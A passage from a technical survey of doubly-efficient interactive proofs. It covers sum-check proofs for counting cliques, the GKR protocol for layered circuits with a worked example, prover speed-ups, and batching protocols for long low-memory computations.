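The prover sends this polynomial. The verifier adds up its values at z = 1, …, 1024, checks that the result is four times the claimed number of cliques, and draws a random z. This leaves only one claim, about the total weight of triangles for one set of weights. The next round reduces it in the same way to a claim about the total weight of connected pairs, which the verifier can compute itself.

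The original protocol of Lund and colleagues works similarly. A table of 0s and 1s with N rows and N columns can show which of N people can do which of N tasks. Its permanent is the number of ways to give each person a different task they can do. Choosing a task for the first person leaves a table with N − 1 rows, so a claim about one permanent becomes up to N claims about smaller ones. To merge the claims for two tables C and D, the prover sends the permanent of C + x(D − C) as a polynomial in x. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 match the claimed permanents of C and D, then draws a random x, leaving one claim about a single table. Babai suggested merging all the claims in a single step, and the clique proof does the same.

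Goldreich considers it an advantage that every claim in this clique proof is about cliques, whereas the sum-check version immediately moves to a polynomial with no clear meaning for the network. The prover also saves time. For cliques of four, it computes the total weight of triangles for about 3n sets of weights, which takes about n^(1+ω) steps, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. With the exponent of about 2.373 known in 2018, this is n^3.37, compared with n⁴ for the sum-check version. The exponent of 9/4 from 2026 lowers it to n^3.25, and with Strassen's method it is n^3.81. However, the prover sends about 5,100 numbers instead of 160.

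*Nearly Optimal Average-Case Complexity of Counting Bicliques Under SETH* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2020) reduced the number of counting problems that the prover must solve from roughly n to a power of log n. Its protocol takes on the order of log n rounds and, unlike the paper's hardness results, does not rely on the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH).

### Locally characterizable sets

The sum-check proof for cliques uses very little that is specific to cliques. A network without a clique of four passes many small tests, one for each choice of four points, and each test reads only six entries of the table. Goldreich and Rothblum call a set of inputs locally characterizable if, for some constant c, an input of length n belongs to the set exactly when it passes all of n^c such tests. Each test may read at most a fixed power of log n positions of the input. Formulas whose size is also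 a power of log n must determine which positions a test reads and whether the input passes.

The prover shows that the number of failed tests is zero. The parties turn the formulas into polynomials by replacing AND, OR and NOT with arithmetic, as for circuits. Each gate at most doubles the degree, so a formula with at most k gates on any path from input to output gives a polynomial of degree at most 2^k. For formulas this small, k only needs to be proportional to log log n, so the degree stays below a power of log n. The parties represent the input by its low-degree extension. The verifier's time is close to n, the prover's is about n^(c+1), and the number of rounds is proportional to log n.

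The claim that no three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero is another example, with one test for each triple. Checking the interactive proof takes close to n steps, compared with about n^1.5 for the certificate of Carmosino and colleagues. But the prover takes about n⁴ steps, while solving the problem directly takes about n².

To reduce the number of rounds, the parties can number the tests in a base larger than 2. In the clique example, each point's number has two digits in base 32, so the polynomial has 8 variables instead of 40 and the protocol takes 8 rounds. The polynomial's degree in each variable rises from 3 to 93, and the prover sends 752 numbers instead of 160. In general, using base h divides the number of rounds by log₂ h and multiplies the work of both parties by roughly h.

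Some claims require testing whether something exists. A set of points in a network is dominating if every other point is connected to at least one of them. To prove that no t points form a dominating set, the prover must show that every choice of t points misses some other point, meaning that none of the t points is connected to it. A choice may miss one point or hundreds, so counting the missed points directly does not work. Goldreich and Rothblum instead use random subsets of the network. The number of missed points in a random subset is odd about half the time if the choice misses at least one point, and always zero if it misses none. After enough subsets, every choice that misses a point has almost certainly produced an odd number at least once, and the parties can express this as a sum of polynomial values. Sending all the random subsets would take the verifier too long, so it sends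 a short random seed from which both parties compute them.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol for circuits also works for locally characterizable sets, but it needs about log² n rounds, while the direct proof needs about log n.

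## The GKR protocol for low-depth circuits

The sum-check proof for cliques works because one short formula expresses the whole claim. Most programs have no such formula, but for any fixed input length one can turn a program into a circuit, so a proof that works for circuits covers far more computations. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum gave such a proof, known as the GKR protocol, in the 2008 paper that introduced doubly-efficient proofs. The full version is *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017). The verifier's work grows with the depth of the circuit and hardly at all with its size, so the protocol saves the most work on computations that can be split among many processors.

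The circuit's gates must be arranged in layers, with the output in layer 0 and the n inputs in layer D. Each gate in a layer i < D adds or multiplies two values from layer i + 1. If a wire skips layers, extra gates that add zero can carry its value across.

### Why checking single gates fails

*Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* (Jin, 2024) starts from a simpler idea. The verifier asks the prover for the two values that went into the output gate and checks that gate. It then does the same for the two gates that produced those values, and so on down to the circuit's input, which it knows. This catches every lie, but the number of questions doubles with each layer and passes a billion after 30 layers.

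The verifier would almost never catch a false output if it saved time by following only one of the two values at each step, chosen at random. The prover has to lie about only one of the two, so the verifier follows the lie all the way down with a probability of about 1 in 2^D.

The GKR protocol replaces the values in each layer with their low-degree extension. If two versions of a layer differ in even one gate, their extensions differ at almost every point, so checking a random point will very likely reveal the difference. The prover first claims a value for the output layer's extension at one point. The prover and verifier reduce this to a claim about one point of the next layer's extension, and repeat this until they reach the input, whose extension the verifier can evaluate itself.

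### One layer as a sum over the next

Suppose each layer has 2^s gates, numbered with s binary digits, and let Vᵢ be the extension of the values in layer i. Two more polynomials describe the wiring. When z, u and v are the numbers of actual gates, addᵢ(z, u, v) is 1 if gate z of layer i adds the values of gates u and v of layer i + 1, and 0 otherwise. The polynomial multᵢ does the same for multiplication. Both have degree at most 1 in every digit. Then

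Vᵢ(z) = Σ [addᵢ(z, u, v) · (Vᵢ₊₁(u) + Vᵢ₊₁(v)) + multᵢ(z, u, v) · Vᵢ₊₁(u) · Vᵢ₊₁(v)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of gates u and v in layer i + 1. If z is an actual gate, only the term for its own two inputs is nonzero, and the equation says what the gate computes. Both sides have degree at most 1 in each digit of z and agree on all actual gates, so they agree at every other point too. (The original equation also sums over the gates of layer i, which allows wiring polynomials of higher degree.)

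To get from a claim Vᵢ(z) = c to a claim about the next layer, the parties take four steps:

1. They run the sum-check protocol on the equation, with the 2s digits of u and v as variables. This leaves a claim about the expression in square brackets at random points u and v.
2. The verifier evaluates the two wiring polynomials at these points. It cannot evaluate Vᵢ₊₁, which would require running the computation, so the prover sends Vᵢ₊₁(u) and Vᵢ₊₁(v). The verifier checks that they give the claimed value.
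3. The verifier now has two claims about layer i + 1. Taking both further down would double the number of claims at every layer. Instead, the prover sends the values of Vᵢ₊₁ on the whole line through u and v, as a polynomial q(t) = Vᵢ₊₁((1 − t)u + tv) of degree at most s.
4. The verifier checks that q(0) and q(1) are the two values the prover sent, and draws a random t. The only remaining claim is that Vᵢ₊₁ has the value q(t) at the point (1 − t)u + tv.

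### A circuit with four inputs

As an example, suppose a circuit has inputs 2, 5, 3 and 1, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. In the middle layer, gate 0 multiplies the first two inputs to get 10, and gate 1 adds the last two to get 4. The output gate multiplies these results to get 40. The extension of the middle layer is V₁(z) = 10 − 6z, and that of the inputs is the polynomial from the earlier table, V₂(x, y) = 2 + x + 3y − 5xy.

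The first layer needs no sum-check because the circuit has a single output gate. The prover claims that the output is 40 and that the gate's inputs are V₁(0) = 10 and V₁(1) = 4. The verifier checks that 10 × 4 = 40. The prover then sends the polynomial 10 − 6z. The verifier checks its values at 0 and 1, then draws z = 3. The new claim is V₁(3) = −8, which is 93 modulo 101.

The wiring between the middle layer and the inputs is

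mult(z, u, v) = (1 − z)(1 − u₁)(1 − u₂)(1 − v₁)v₂ and add(z, u, v) = z u₁(1 − u₂)v₁v₂.

At z = 3, the multiplication gate has the weight 1 − 3 = −2 and the addition gate has the weight 3. The sum is −2 × (2 × 5) + 3 × (3 + 1) = −8, as claimed. The verifier doesn't compute this sum. It runs the sum-check protocol over the four digits instead:

| Variable | Message | Values at 0 and 1 | Claimed sum | Challenge | New claim |
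|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 13X² + 19X + 81 | 81 and 12 | 93 | 2 | 70 |
| u₂ | 11X² + 20X + 70 | 70 and 0 | 70 | 4 | 23 |
| v₁ | 42X² + 56X + 13 | 13 and 10 | 23 | 3 | 54 |
| v₂ | 64X² + 91X | 0 and 54 | 54 | 6 | 22 |

The random points are u = (2, 4) and v = (3, 6). The verifier computes that mult is 72 and add is 80 at these points. The prover sends V₂(2, 4) = 77 and V₂(3, 6) = 34, and the verifier checks that 72 × 77 × 34 + 80 × (77 + 34) leaves the remainder 22.

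The line through the two points is (2 + t, 4 + 2t). The prover's polynomial on this line is 91t² + 68t + 77, which is 77 at t = 0 and 34 at t = 1. The verifier draws t = 5, so the last claim is V₂(7, 14) = 66. The verifier computes 2 + 7 + 42 − 490 = −439, which is 66 modulo 101, and accepts.

### The theorem and its costs

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every problem with log-space uniform Boolean circuits of size S and depth D has an interactive proof with the following properties, where polylog(S) stands for a fixed power of log S:

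- The honest prover runs in time polynomial in S.
- The verifier runs in time (n + D) · polylog(S) and uses memory proportional to log S.
- The parties exchange D · polylog(S) bits.
- Completeness is perfect, and the soundness error is at most 1/2.

A circuit with 1,000 layers of 2²⁰ gates has about a billion gates. For each layer, the prover sends 40 sum-check polynomials with three coefficients each and one line polynomial with 21, for a total of 141 numbers. With a 61-bit prime, the prover sends about 1.1 megabytes over all the layers. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) uses the same message format, modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, in a task where an AI agent has to play the prover.

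The verifier needs little memory because it can discard its data on each layer once it moves to the next. It keeps only the layer number, the current point and the claimed value at that point.

Evaluating the input's extension usually takes the verifier longer than everything else. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler (2011), in *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, point out that the verifier can do this while it uploads the data, without storing the data. The final point, (7, 14) in the example, depends only on the verifier's own challenges, so the verifier can draw them all beforehand. For each data item, it then adds the item's value times a weight to a running total, which takes about log n operations. A retailer could send every transaction to a cloud provider, keep a few numbers, and check a computation on the full data later. The verifier must keep the point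 secret until the protocol reveals it.

### A false claim on its way down

Suppose the prover in the example claims that the output is 41. It has to name two numbers whose product is 41, such as 41 and 1, and then send a line polynomial with these values at 0 and 1, in this case 41 − 40z. The true polynomial is 10 − 6z. The two agree only at z = 93, so the verifier draws a different z with probability 100/101. If it draws z = 3, the prover has to defend the claim that V₁(3) = 22, although the true value is 93.

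The next layer's sum-check therefore starts from a false total. The prover's four messages are polynomials of degree at most 2, so the claim becomes true during the rounds with probability at most 8/101. Otherwise, the sum-check ends with a false value for the expression at random points u and v. The verifier has computed the wiring polynomials itself, so the prover can match the false value only by lying about V₂(u), V₂(v) or both.

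The prover's line polynomial then differs from the true one. Two distinct polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the verifier misses the lie with probability at most 2/101. Otherwise, the last claim gives a false value for the input's extension, and the verifier rejects after evaluating it. Overall, the prover escapes detection with probability at most 11/101. With a 61-bit prime p, the bound is 11/p, or less than 5 × 10⁻¹⁸.

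In a larger circuit, a false claim about one layer turns into a true claim about the next with probability at most 4s/p in the sum-check and s/p on the line. Over D layers the soundness error is therefore at most 5sD/p, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the circuit with a billion gates. The original equation has an extra sum, and its wiring polynomials have degree up to δ in each variable. Its bound is 7mDδ/p, where m is the number of digits in a gate's number in the base the parties use.

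*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) gives a version of this proof with a computer-checked central probability bound. It proves the last step, from that bound to the verifier's decision, by hand. All these proofs assume that the verifier picks each challenge at random after receiving the message that the challenge tests. So they don't cover a non-interactive version that computes the challenges with a hash function, and researchers have found an attack on that version.

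By the same argument, even a prover whose output is correct will almost certainly fail if it deviates from the prescribed messages at any point, because it must defend a false claim from then on. This property is called unambiguity, and *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* uses it to combine many proofs into one.

### Evaluating the wiring without reading the circuit

The soundness proof depends on the verifier knowing the correct values of the wiring polynomials. With regular wiring it can compute them from a formula. Suppose each of the 2²⁰ gates in a layer multiplies two neighbouring values from the layer below, so that gate z reads the gates whose numbers are z followed by 0 and z followed by 1. Then

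mult(z, u, v) = (1 − u₂₁)v₂₁ · Π [zⱼuⱼvⱼ + (1 − zⱼ)(1 − uⱼ)(1 − vⱼ)],

where the product runs over the first twenty digits. Each factor is 1 when the three digits match and 0 when they do not. The verifier multiplies 22 factors and never goes through the million gates.

Log-space uniform circuits can have less regular wiring, and evaluating their wiring polynomials may take far more time than the verifier has. Goldwasser and colleagues let the prover supply these values and prove them correct. Computing such a value takes little memory, and low-memory computations have special circuits whose wiring follows a simple formula. The parties can therefore check the value by running the protocol on one of these circuits, which avoids the original problem.

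Goldreich avoids the second proof by changing the circuit. His new circuit first constructs the description of the original circuit and then simulates the original on the input. A short formula describes the wiring of both parts. The simulation makes the circuit deeper by a factor of about log n, so the protocol takes about D log² n rounds instead of D log n.

Neither method works for every circuit that a polynomial-time program can generate. Jin says nobody knows how to give the verifier quick access to the wiring in that general case.

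For an irregular circuit, the verifier does the preprocessing before the input arrives. It draws all its challenges, goes through the whole circuit to evaluate the wiring polynomials at the resulting points, and keeps only these values and the challenges. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the verifier can use them only once, because the prover knows the challenges after the first run.

To spread the work over many inputs, the verifier therefore has to check them together. In each round, it can send the same challenge for every input, as long as the prover has first sent its messages for all of them. In 2013, Victor Vu, Srinath Setty, Andrew Blumberg and Michael Walfish built a system that checks computations in batches. It compiles programs from a high-level language into irregular circuits.

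Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, reduced the verifier's work for programs that apply the same steps to many separate pieces of data, such as every record in a database. The steps can be arbitrarily irregular. The verifier preprocesses the circuit for one piece, so the preprocessing time does not depend on the number of pieces.

### Making the prover faster

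The theorem guarantees only that the prover's time is polynomial in S. According to Thaler, a direct implementation takes at least on the order of S³ steps. The original equation has one term for every combination of a gate and two possible inputs, so a single layer of a million gates gives 10¹⁸ terms.

Nearly all of these terms are zero, because each gate has only one pair of inputs. Cormode and colleagues chose wiring polynomials for which every gate contributes one term to each of the prover's messages. The prover goes through the gates once per message, and the number of messages per layer is proportional to log S, so its total time is proportional to S log S. They also built the first full implementation, which they described as "not yet practical for everyday use". *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (2012) presents a parallel version, and Thaler reports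 that its prover is 40 to 100 times faster.

The factor log S still made the prover more than ten times slower on circuits with a few million gates. Thaler removed it for circuits with regular wiring. Once the verifier has fixed a digit, the prover can merge the terms of many gates, so each message takes about half as much work as the one before. The total work is then about S + S/2 + S/4 + …, which is less than 2S.

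Thaler tested this on matrix multiplication and on counting the distinct items in a stream. The new prover was 200 to 250 times faster than that of Cormode and colleagues, and took less than ten times as long as a C++ program that evaluated the same circuit without proving anything. The prover ran about 30 times faster still on a graphics processor, so it finished sooner than the plain program did on an ordinary processor. These comparisons leave out the extra work of using a circuit instead of an ordinary program. A processor compares two 64-bit numbers in a single instruction, while a circuit that works on their binary digits needs at least one gate per digit.

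In 2019 Tiancheng Xie and colleagues extended linear time to irregular layered circuits with a system called Libra. They split each layer's sum-check into two halves, first over the digits of u and then over those of v. For the first half, the prover needs a table of how much each gate u in the layer below contributes through all the gates that read it. It can build this table in one pass over the wires, since a gate that multiplies u and v adds its weight times v's value to the entry for u. The second half needs a similar table for v. The verifier still has to evaluate the wiring polynomials, so Libra removes the penalty for irregular circuits only for the prover.

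With tables like these, the prover repeats a few simple operations many times. It computes a message from the table, receives a challenge r, and replaces each pair of entries a and b with a + r(b − a), which halves the table. The pairs do not depend on one another, so the work suits graphics processors. *zkDuel* (2026) compares ways of programming this loop on such processors and notes that the formula understates the work, because in the large fields that cryptographic systems use, one number fills several machine words and each multiplication requires many machine multiplications. The amount of work also depends on the statement to be proved, which determines the number of tables and the degree of the messages.

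### Matrix products without a circuit

For some computations, the best improvement is not to use a circuit at all. To check a product C = AB of two 4096 × 4096 matrices, Thaler applies the sum-check protocol directly to the definition of the product. If A, B and C also stand for the matrices' extensions, then C(x, y) is the sum of A(x, k) · B(k, y) over all 4,096 values of k.

The verifier picks random points x and y and evaluates C(x, y) from the matrix the prover sent. The sum-check takes twelve rounds, one for each binary digit of k, and the prover sends 36 numbers in all. The verifier then evaluates A and B at one point each. It does about as many multiplications as in Freivalds' check. The prover can compute C by any method and then needs about 34 million more multiplications, or 0.05% of what the schoolbook method takes.

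Freivalds' check requires the verifier to have all of C, but Thaler's protocol needs only a claim about one point of C's extension, which it reduces to claims about one point in each of the extensions of A and B. When a computation multiplies matrices repeatedly, the prover therefore never has to send the intermediate results. Thaler uses the protocol to prove the diameter of a network, which is the largest distance between any two nodes. The total communication is only a power of log n, and the prover does little more than run the best known algorithm for the problem.

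### Rounded numbers

Finite-field arithmetic is exact, but much of scientific computing and machine learning uses numbers that the computer rounds after every operation. One solution is to scale and round the data in advance, then prove an exact computation on the rounded data. Such a proof does not directly show how close the output is to the true answer.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adapts the GKR protocol so that the prover and verifier can both round numbers. The circuit works on complex numbers, and the prover claims that y is close to the exact output C(x). For any error Δ the verifier will tolerate, there is a smaller error Δ₀ such that the verifier always accepts the honest prover if y is within Δ₀ of C(x), and very probably rejects if y is more than Δ away.

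Adding a small tolerance to each check of an exact protocol would make it unsound. Two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point, but their values there can easily be close. A prover could start with a large error and shrink it slightly in each round until it fits within the tolerance. Das and colleagues limit this by labelling the gates with complex numbers on the unit circle, which lets them bound how fast an error shrinks, and by calculating the tolerances backwards from the input layer.

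The line step is a problem because most points on a line between two points of the circle are not on the circle. The protocol skips this step and combines the two claims with a random weight, so the next sum-check checks a weighted sum of two values.

Once the honest prover has the gate values, it computes its messages with on the order of S log S operations. However, its answer must be more accurate than the verifier's guarantee, and the bound on the extra bits needed grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth. A deep computation would need much more precision than the number formats normally used to run it provide.

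### Shallow and deep computations

The protocol is worth using when D is much smaller than the number of steps in the computation. Adding up a list, multiplying matrices, sorting and solving systems of linear equations all have circuits whose depth is at most a fixed power of log n. Problems that have polynomial-size circuits of this depth form the class NC. Running a neural network on one input is also a fairly shallow computation, since each layer is mostly matrix multiplication. *zkComposer* (2026) notes that modern systems for proving neural network computations use the GKR protocol.

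A computation that looks sequential may also have a shallow circuit. Checking whether a route connects two points in a network of 1,024 points normally means following the connections step by step, and the route may have up to 1,023 of them. A circuit can instead start with the table of direct connections and compute which points are at most two steps apart, then four, then eight. Ten doublings cover every route. Each doubling takes one layer of AND gates and ten layers of OR gates, so the circuit's depth is about 110.

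This circuit has about 21 billion gates, while a direct search takes around a million steps, few enough for the verifier to do itself. The method is useful when the network is too large to write out but the input describes it briefly. Goldwasser and colleagues apply it to the possible states of a program. Two states are connected if one step of the program leads from one to the other, and the program accepts its input if a route leads from the starting state to an accepting one. A program with s bits of memory has about 2^s states, and the circuit has depth about s², however long the program runs.

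For a program that runs for T steps, the prover then takes time polynomial in T · 2^s. This is good enough if s is proportional to log n, because 2^s is a power of n. This running time improves on the proofs behind IP = PSPACE, whose provers take more than polynomial time even on such programs. But for programs that use more memory, the prover's time is again exponential.

Other computations, such as repeatedly squaring a number modulo a large composite number, have no known shortcut unless the prime factors are known. For a billion squarings, the circuit is at least a billion layers deep, and the verifier would do more work than the program. The theorem still gives a proof for every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, with a verifier that needs only about log n bits of memory, but for deep circuits the verifier saves no time. In 2016, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron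 Rothblum found a different construction that does save the verifier time on long computations, for programs whose memory is small compared with their running time.

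## Long computations that need little memory

The GKR protocol doesn't save the verifier time on long computations that have no shallow circuit. But if a program needs little memory, its complete state at any moment is short. The state consists of the contents of the memory and the current position in the program, and together with the input it determines everything the program does afterwards.

The prover can therefore record the state at regular intervals and send these records to the verifier. This replaces one claim about T steps with k claims about T/k steps each. For example, suppose a program starts with 2 and squares modulo 101 eight times, giving 4, 16, 54, 88, 68, 79, 80 and 37. If the prover sends every second value, the verifier has to check four claims, namely that two squarings lead from 2 to 16, from 16 to 88, from 88 to 79, and from 79 to 37.

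Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2020) use this idea to build proofs for long computations out of proofs for shorter ones in *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation*, the full version of their 2016 paper. The verifier gains nothing by simply running the shorter proof once for each of the k claims, because checking a computation that is k times as long then takes k times as much work.

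Checking only a random sample of the claims takes less work but is unsafe. In the example, a dishonest prover could replace 88 with 89 and continue correctly from there to 31 and then 78. Only the claim that 16 leads to 89 would be false. If the prover does this in a computation split into 1,000 pieces, a verifier who checks ten at random misses the false one 99% of the time.

The verifier needs a batch protocol, which checks k claims together with little more work than checking one and rejects if even one claim is false. *Overview of the doubly-efficient interactive proof systems of RRR* (Goldreich, 2017) points out that the proofs behind IP = PSPACE already achieve this for the verifier. Checking k claims one after another takes only about log k more bits of memory than checking one, and the verifier's time in those proofs grows with the fourth power of the memory. For programs with 1,000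 bits of memory, checking a million claims together would take the verifier only about 8% longer than checking one. But the prover would again need exponential time.

### How checksums spread the error

Reingold and colleagues first explain their batch protocol for claims that each have exactly one valid certificate. The prover encodes each of the k certificates so that a verifier can test it by reading a few random positions, then writes the encoded certificates as the rows of a table. Sending the whole table would take a lot of communication, but if the prover had not fixed the table in advance, it could make up answers to suit the columns the verifier chooses.

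The prover therefore has to send a checksum of every column first. A simple checksum consists of the sum of the entries and the sum of the entries after multiplying each by its row number. For a column with the entries 7, 3, 9, 4 and 1, these are 24 and 61. Suppose a dishonest prover wants to use 10 instead of 9 in the third row and sends 25 and 64. The two sums are too large by 1 and 3. If only one entry has changed, it must have increased by 1 and be in row 3/1 = 3, so the prover is committed to that specific false entry before the verifier asks anything.

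A checksum with 2d such sums, using higher powers of the row number, does the same for up to d changed entries. The arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than the number of rows. A plain sum is not enough. If the entries are bits and the checksum shows only whether their total is even or odd, a prover with two false claims can use the same made-up answers for both, and they cancel out.

After receiving the checksums, the verifier does two things:

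1. It picks a few random columns, and the prover sends them in full. The verifier compares them with the checksums and tests each row's certificate at these positions.
2. It picks somewhat more than k/d random rows, and the prover sends their complete certificates. The verifier checks that they are valid and agree with the columns it already has.

Suppose one claim is false. If the prover's columns differ from the true ones in at most d rows, the checksums have already fixed its answers. The made-up certificate is then an ordinary written proof of a false statement, and the random columns very probably expose it. If the columns differ in more than d rows, the verifier's random rows very probably include one of them. The prover cannot defend the altered entries there, because each claim has only one valid certificate, so the verifier catches it lying about claims that are true, a point Reingold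 and colleagues emphasise.

For 10,000 claims and d = 100, ignoring logarithmic factors, the prover sends a few hundred certificates' worth of data instead of 10,000. The parties can reduce the amount of data further by applying the same method to the selected rows instead of sending those rows' certificates.

### Unambiguous proofs

The method needs each claim to have only one valid certificate, because a prover with two could switch between them and the verifier could not reject the switch. Claims about long computations generally have interactive proofs instead of short certificates, so Reingold and colleagues introduced a version of uniqueness for interactive proofs.

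They call a proof unambiguous if any departure from the prescribed messages very probably leads to rejection, as in the GKR protocol. (Goldreich's definition requires the verifier to accept with probability below 1/2 after such a departure.) Unambiguity restricts the prover even when the statement is true, whereas ordinary soundness restricts it only when the statement is false. The prescribed first message for a false statement causes the verifier to reject, so any attempt to prove the statement is a departure, which makes soundness a special case of unambiguity.

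The sum-check protocol is also unambiguous. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the verifier without revealing why the statement is true, are ambiguous by design because the honest prover chooses its messages at random and the verifier would accept many different ones.

The parties batch an unambiguous proof by holding k conversations at once. The verifier sends the same random challenges in all of them, and in each round the prover sends only checksums of its k messages. Checking a complete record of one conversation afterwards is not enough, because by then the prover knows all the challenges and can easily make up a different conversation that passes every check.

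To fix this, the parties repeat the conversation from each round to the end, with new challenges. If the prover's record first differs from the prescribed messages in round five, the verifier will very probably reject in the repetition that starts there. A conversation with ℓ rounds needs ℓ repetitions, and this added work multiplies each time the parties use the batch protocol to move on to longer computations.

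### Three limits on the running time

The batch protocol turns a proof for t steps into a proof for kt steps. Applying it repeatedly, starting with very short computations, gives proofs for long ones, provided the overhead doesn't grow too much. The table shows the limits on the running time T that researchers have reached this way for programs whose memory is polynomial in n. The prover's time is polynomial in T and the verifier's is polynomial in n. The last column sets all hidden constants to 1 and assumes δ = 0.1 in the first row. It only compares how fast the limits grow, since each of the three results covers every polynomial running time.

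| Result | Longest running time T | Limit for n = 2²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016 | n^O((log n)^δ), for a small constant δ | n^1.3 |
| Berger, Goyal, Hong and Kalai, 2025 | n^O(√(log n / log log n)) | n^2.2 |
| Chen, Hong, Kalai and Xi, 2026 | n^O(log n) | n^20 |

The 2016 construction also uses a constant number of rounds when the running time is polynomial and the memory is small. According to Goldreich, it works for programs that use up to n^0.499 bits of memory, and the verifier runs in near-linear time. The limit is just under the square root of n because the verifier's time is roughly n + S² · n^ε, where S is the memory and ε is a constant the designer can choose.

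A smaller ε makes the messages shorter but requires more rounds, up to a bound of (1/ε)^O(1/ε). Without the hidden constant, this bound is 256 for ε = 1/4 and ten billion for ε = 1/10. A program with n^0.499 bits of memory leaves room only for a factor of n^0.002, so the bound is astronomically large, although the number of rounds does not depend on n. Reingold and colleagues argue that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. A constant-round proof with communication below every power of n would imply a general two-message speed-up for such computations, which they think unlikely.

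Bonnie Berger, Rohan Goyal, Matthew Hong and Yael Tauman Kalai reduced the communication needed for batching in *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*. In the 2016 protocol, the prover reveals some positions in all k conversations, which takes at least k bits. In the 2025 protocol, the prover uses the GKR protocol to show that the verifier would have accepted all the conversations from which the checksums were computed. The circuit for this is shallow because it can check the conversations in parallel. The 2025 protocol also treats the ℓ repetitions as separate short conversations instead of merging them into one conversation with longer messages. Later steps then reduce the number of these short conversations along with the others.

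Each use of the 2025 batch protocol multiplies the number of rounds by a factor L, a fixed power of log n. It also multiplies the communication per round by about the current number of rounds and by another power of log n. After m uses there are about L^m rounds, and the communication has grown by roughly L · L² · … · L^m, which is about L^(m²/2). This stays polynomial in n only while m² is at most proportional to log n / log log n. Each use multiplies the length of the computation by a fixed power of n, so the longest possible running time is about n^m, which gives the limit in the table.

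### Proofs of proximity

The 2025 and 2026 protocols both reduce a claim about a large table to a claim about a few of its rows. To do this, they use an interactive proof of proximity, a type of proof that Guy Rothblum, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson developed in 2013. Its verifier reads only a few positions of a long input, so it cannot notice every small change. The soundness condition is therefore weaker than usual, requiring the verifier to reject only inputs that are far from valid, meaning that they differ from every valid input in more than d positions.

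A 2020 proof of proximity works for properties that a shallow circuit can check. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the communication is about d and the verifier reads about n/d positions of the input. If the input has a trillion positions and d is a million, both are about a million. In the version for tables, d is a number of rows and the verifier reads whole rows.

Suppose a table has 1,024 rows, and at least 32 of them would have to change for the table to satisfy some condition. The parties first use the GKR protocol to turn the condition into claims about the table's low-degree extension. They then split these into claims about the upper and lower halves of the table, shuffle the rows of the lower half, and add a random multiple of each one to a row of the upper half. This produces a table of 512 rows, about 32 of which would still have to change to satisfy the combined claims, because the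 shuffle pairs few of the wrong rows with each other.

After four such foldings, 64 rows remain and a large share of them are wrong. The prover sends these 64 rows, and the verifier rejects immediately if they do not satisfy the final claims. If they do satisfy them, many of the rows must differ from those produced by folding the actual table. The verifier picks a few rows at random and very probably includes at least one that differs. Each folded row combines only 16 of the original rows, so the parties are left with a false claim about 16 rows instead of 1,024.

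### The 2026 protocol in four steps

Chen and colleagues batch the claims about computation steps directly, without first having an interactive proof for each. They do not need unambiguous proofs for this, because a program that makes no random choices can go through only one sequence of states from a given start. (For programs that do toss coins, Reingold and colleagues let the verifier send a short random seed first, from which both parties compute all the coin tosses.)

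The protocol Batch(T, k) checks k claims, each saying that T steps lead from one given state to another. The prover divides each computation into λ equal pieces and writes a table M, whose row i contains the starting state of claim i, the λ − 1 states between the pieces, and the final state. Each pair of neighbouring states in a row gives a shorter claim, so M contains kλ shorter claims.

1. **Checksums.** The prover sends a checksum of every column of M. At most one table within d rows of the true one can match these checksums.
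2. **Fewer steps.** The parties run Batch(T/λ, kλ) on the shorter claims. The verifier does not look at M. It ends up with a condition that M should satisfy, which a shallow circuit can check.
3. **Proof of proximity.** The prover shows that M satisfies this condition and matches the checksums. This leaves the verifier with about k/d rows and a new condition on them.
4. **Fewer claims.** The parties run Batch(T, k/d) on the claims in these rows, and check the new condition at the same time.

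The protocol calls itself twice, once with shorter computations and once with fewer claims. It stops when T is small, because the parties can then check all the claims by running the GKR protocol on one shallow circuit. When k is small, the prover sends M itself, so the verifier needs no checksums or proof of proximity and the parties go straight to Batch(T/λ, kλ).

For example, if a computation has a billion steps and λ = 1,000, the prover first sends 999 intermediate states, which gives 1,000 claims that each cover a million steps. Step 2 turns these into a million claims that each cover 1,000 steps, and step 4 leaves a few claims that each cover a million steps. The prover then divides those in the same way.

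### Why a false claim fails

Suppose that at least one of the k claims is false, and let M be the table produced by running the program correctly from every starting state. The prover has sent some checksums, and there are two cases.

**If no table within d rows of M matches the checksums,** M is far from satisfying the requirements in step 3. The proof of proximity then very probably ends with a condition that the selected rows of M do not meet.

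**One table M′ within d rows of M matches the checksums.** The prover is now committed to M′, although it has not sent it. The verifier makes sure that each row of M′ starts and ends with the states in the original claim. One of these original claims is false, so at least one of the shorter claims in M′ must be false, because if they were all true, they would lead from the starting state to the claimed final state. Step 2 therefore very probably produces a condition that M′ does not satisfy. No other table within d rows of M matches the checksums, so M is again far from meeting all the requirements, and step 3 works as before.

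In the example with squares, the correct row is 2, 16, 88, 79, 37 and the dishonest prover's row is 2, 16, 89, 31, 78. The false shorter claim in the prover's row is from 16 to 89. If this row is among 1,000 otherwise correct ones, M′ differs from M in only one row, so sampling rows would rarely find it. But after step 2, no table within d rows of M is acceptable, and the proof of proximity needs to examine only about k/d rows.

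Step 4 then starts from either a false claim about a computation or a condition that the true states do not meet. The same argument applies to this step, with fewer claims. The error probabilities of all the calls add up, so each call must be reliable enough to keep the sum small.

### What the verifier has to pay

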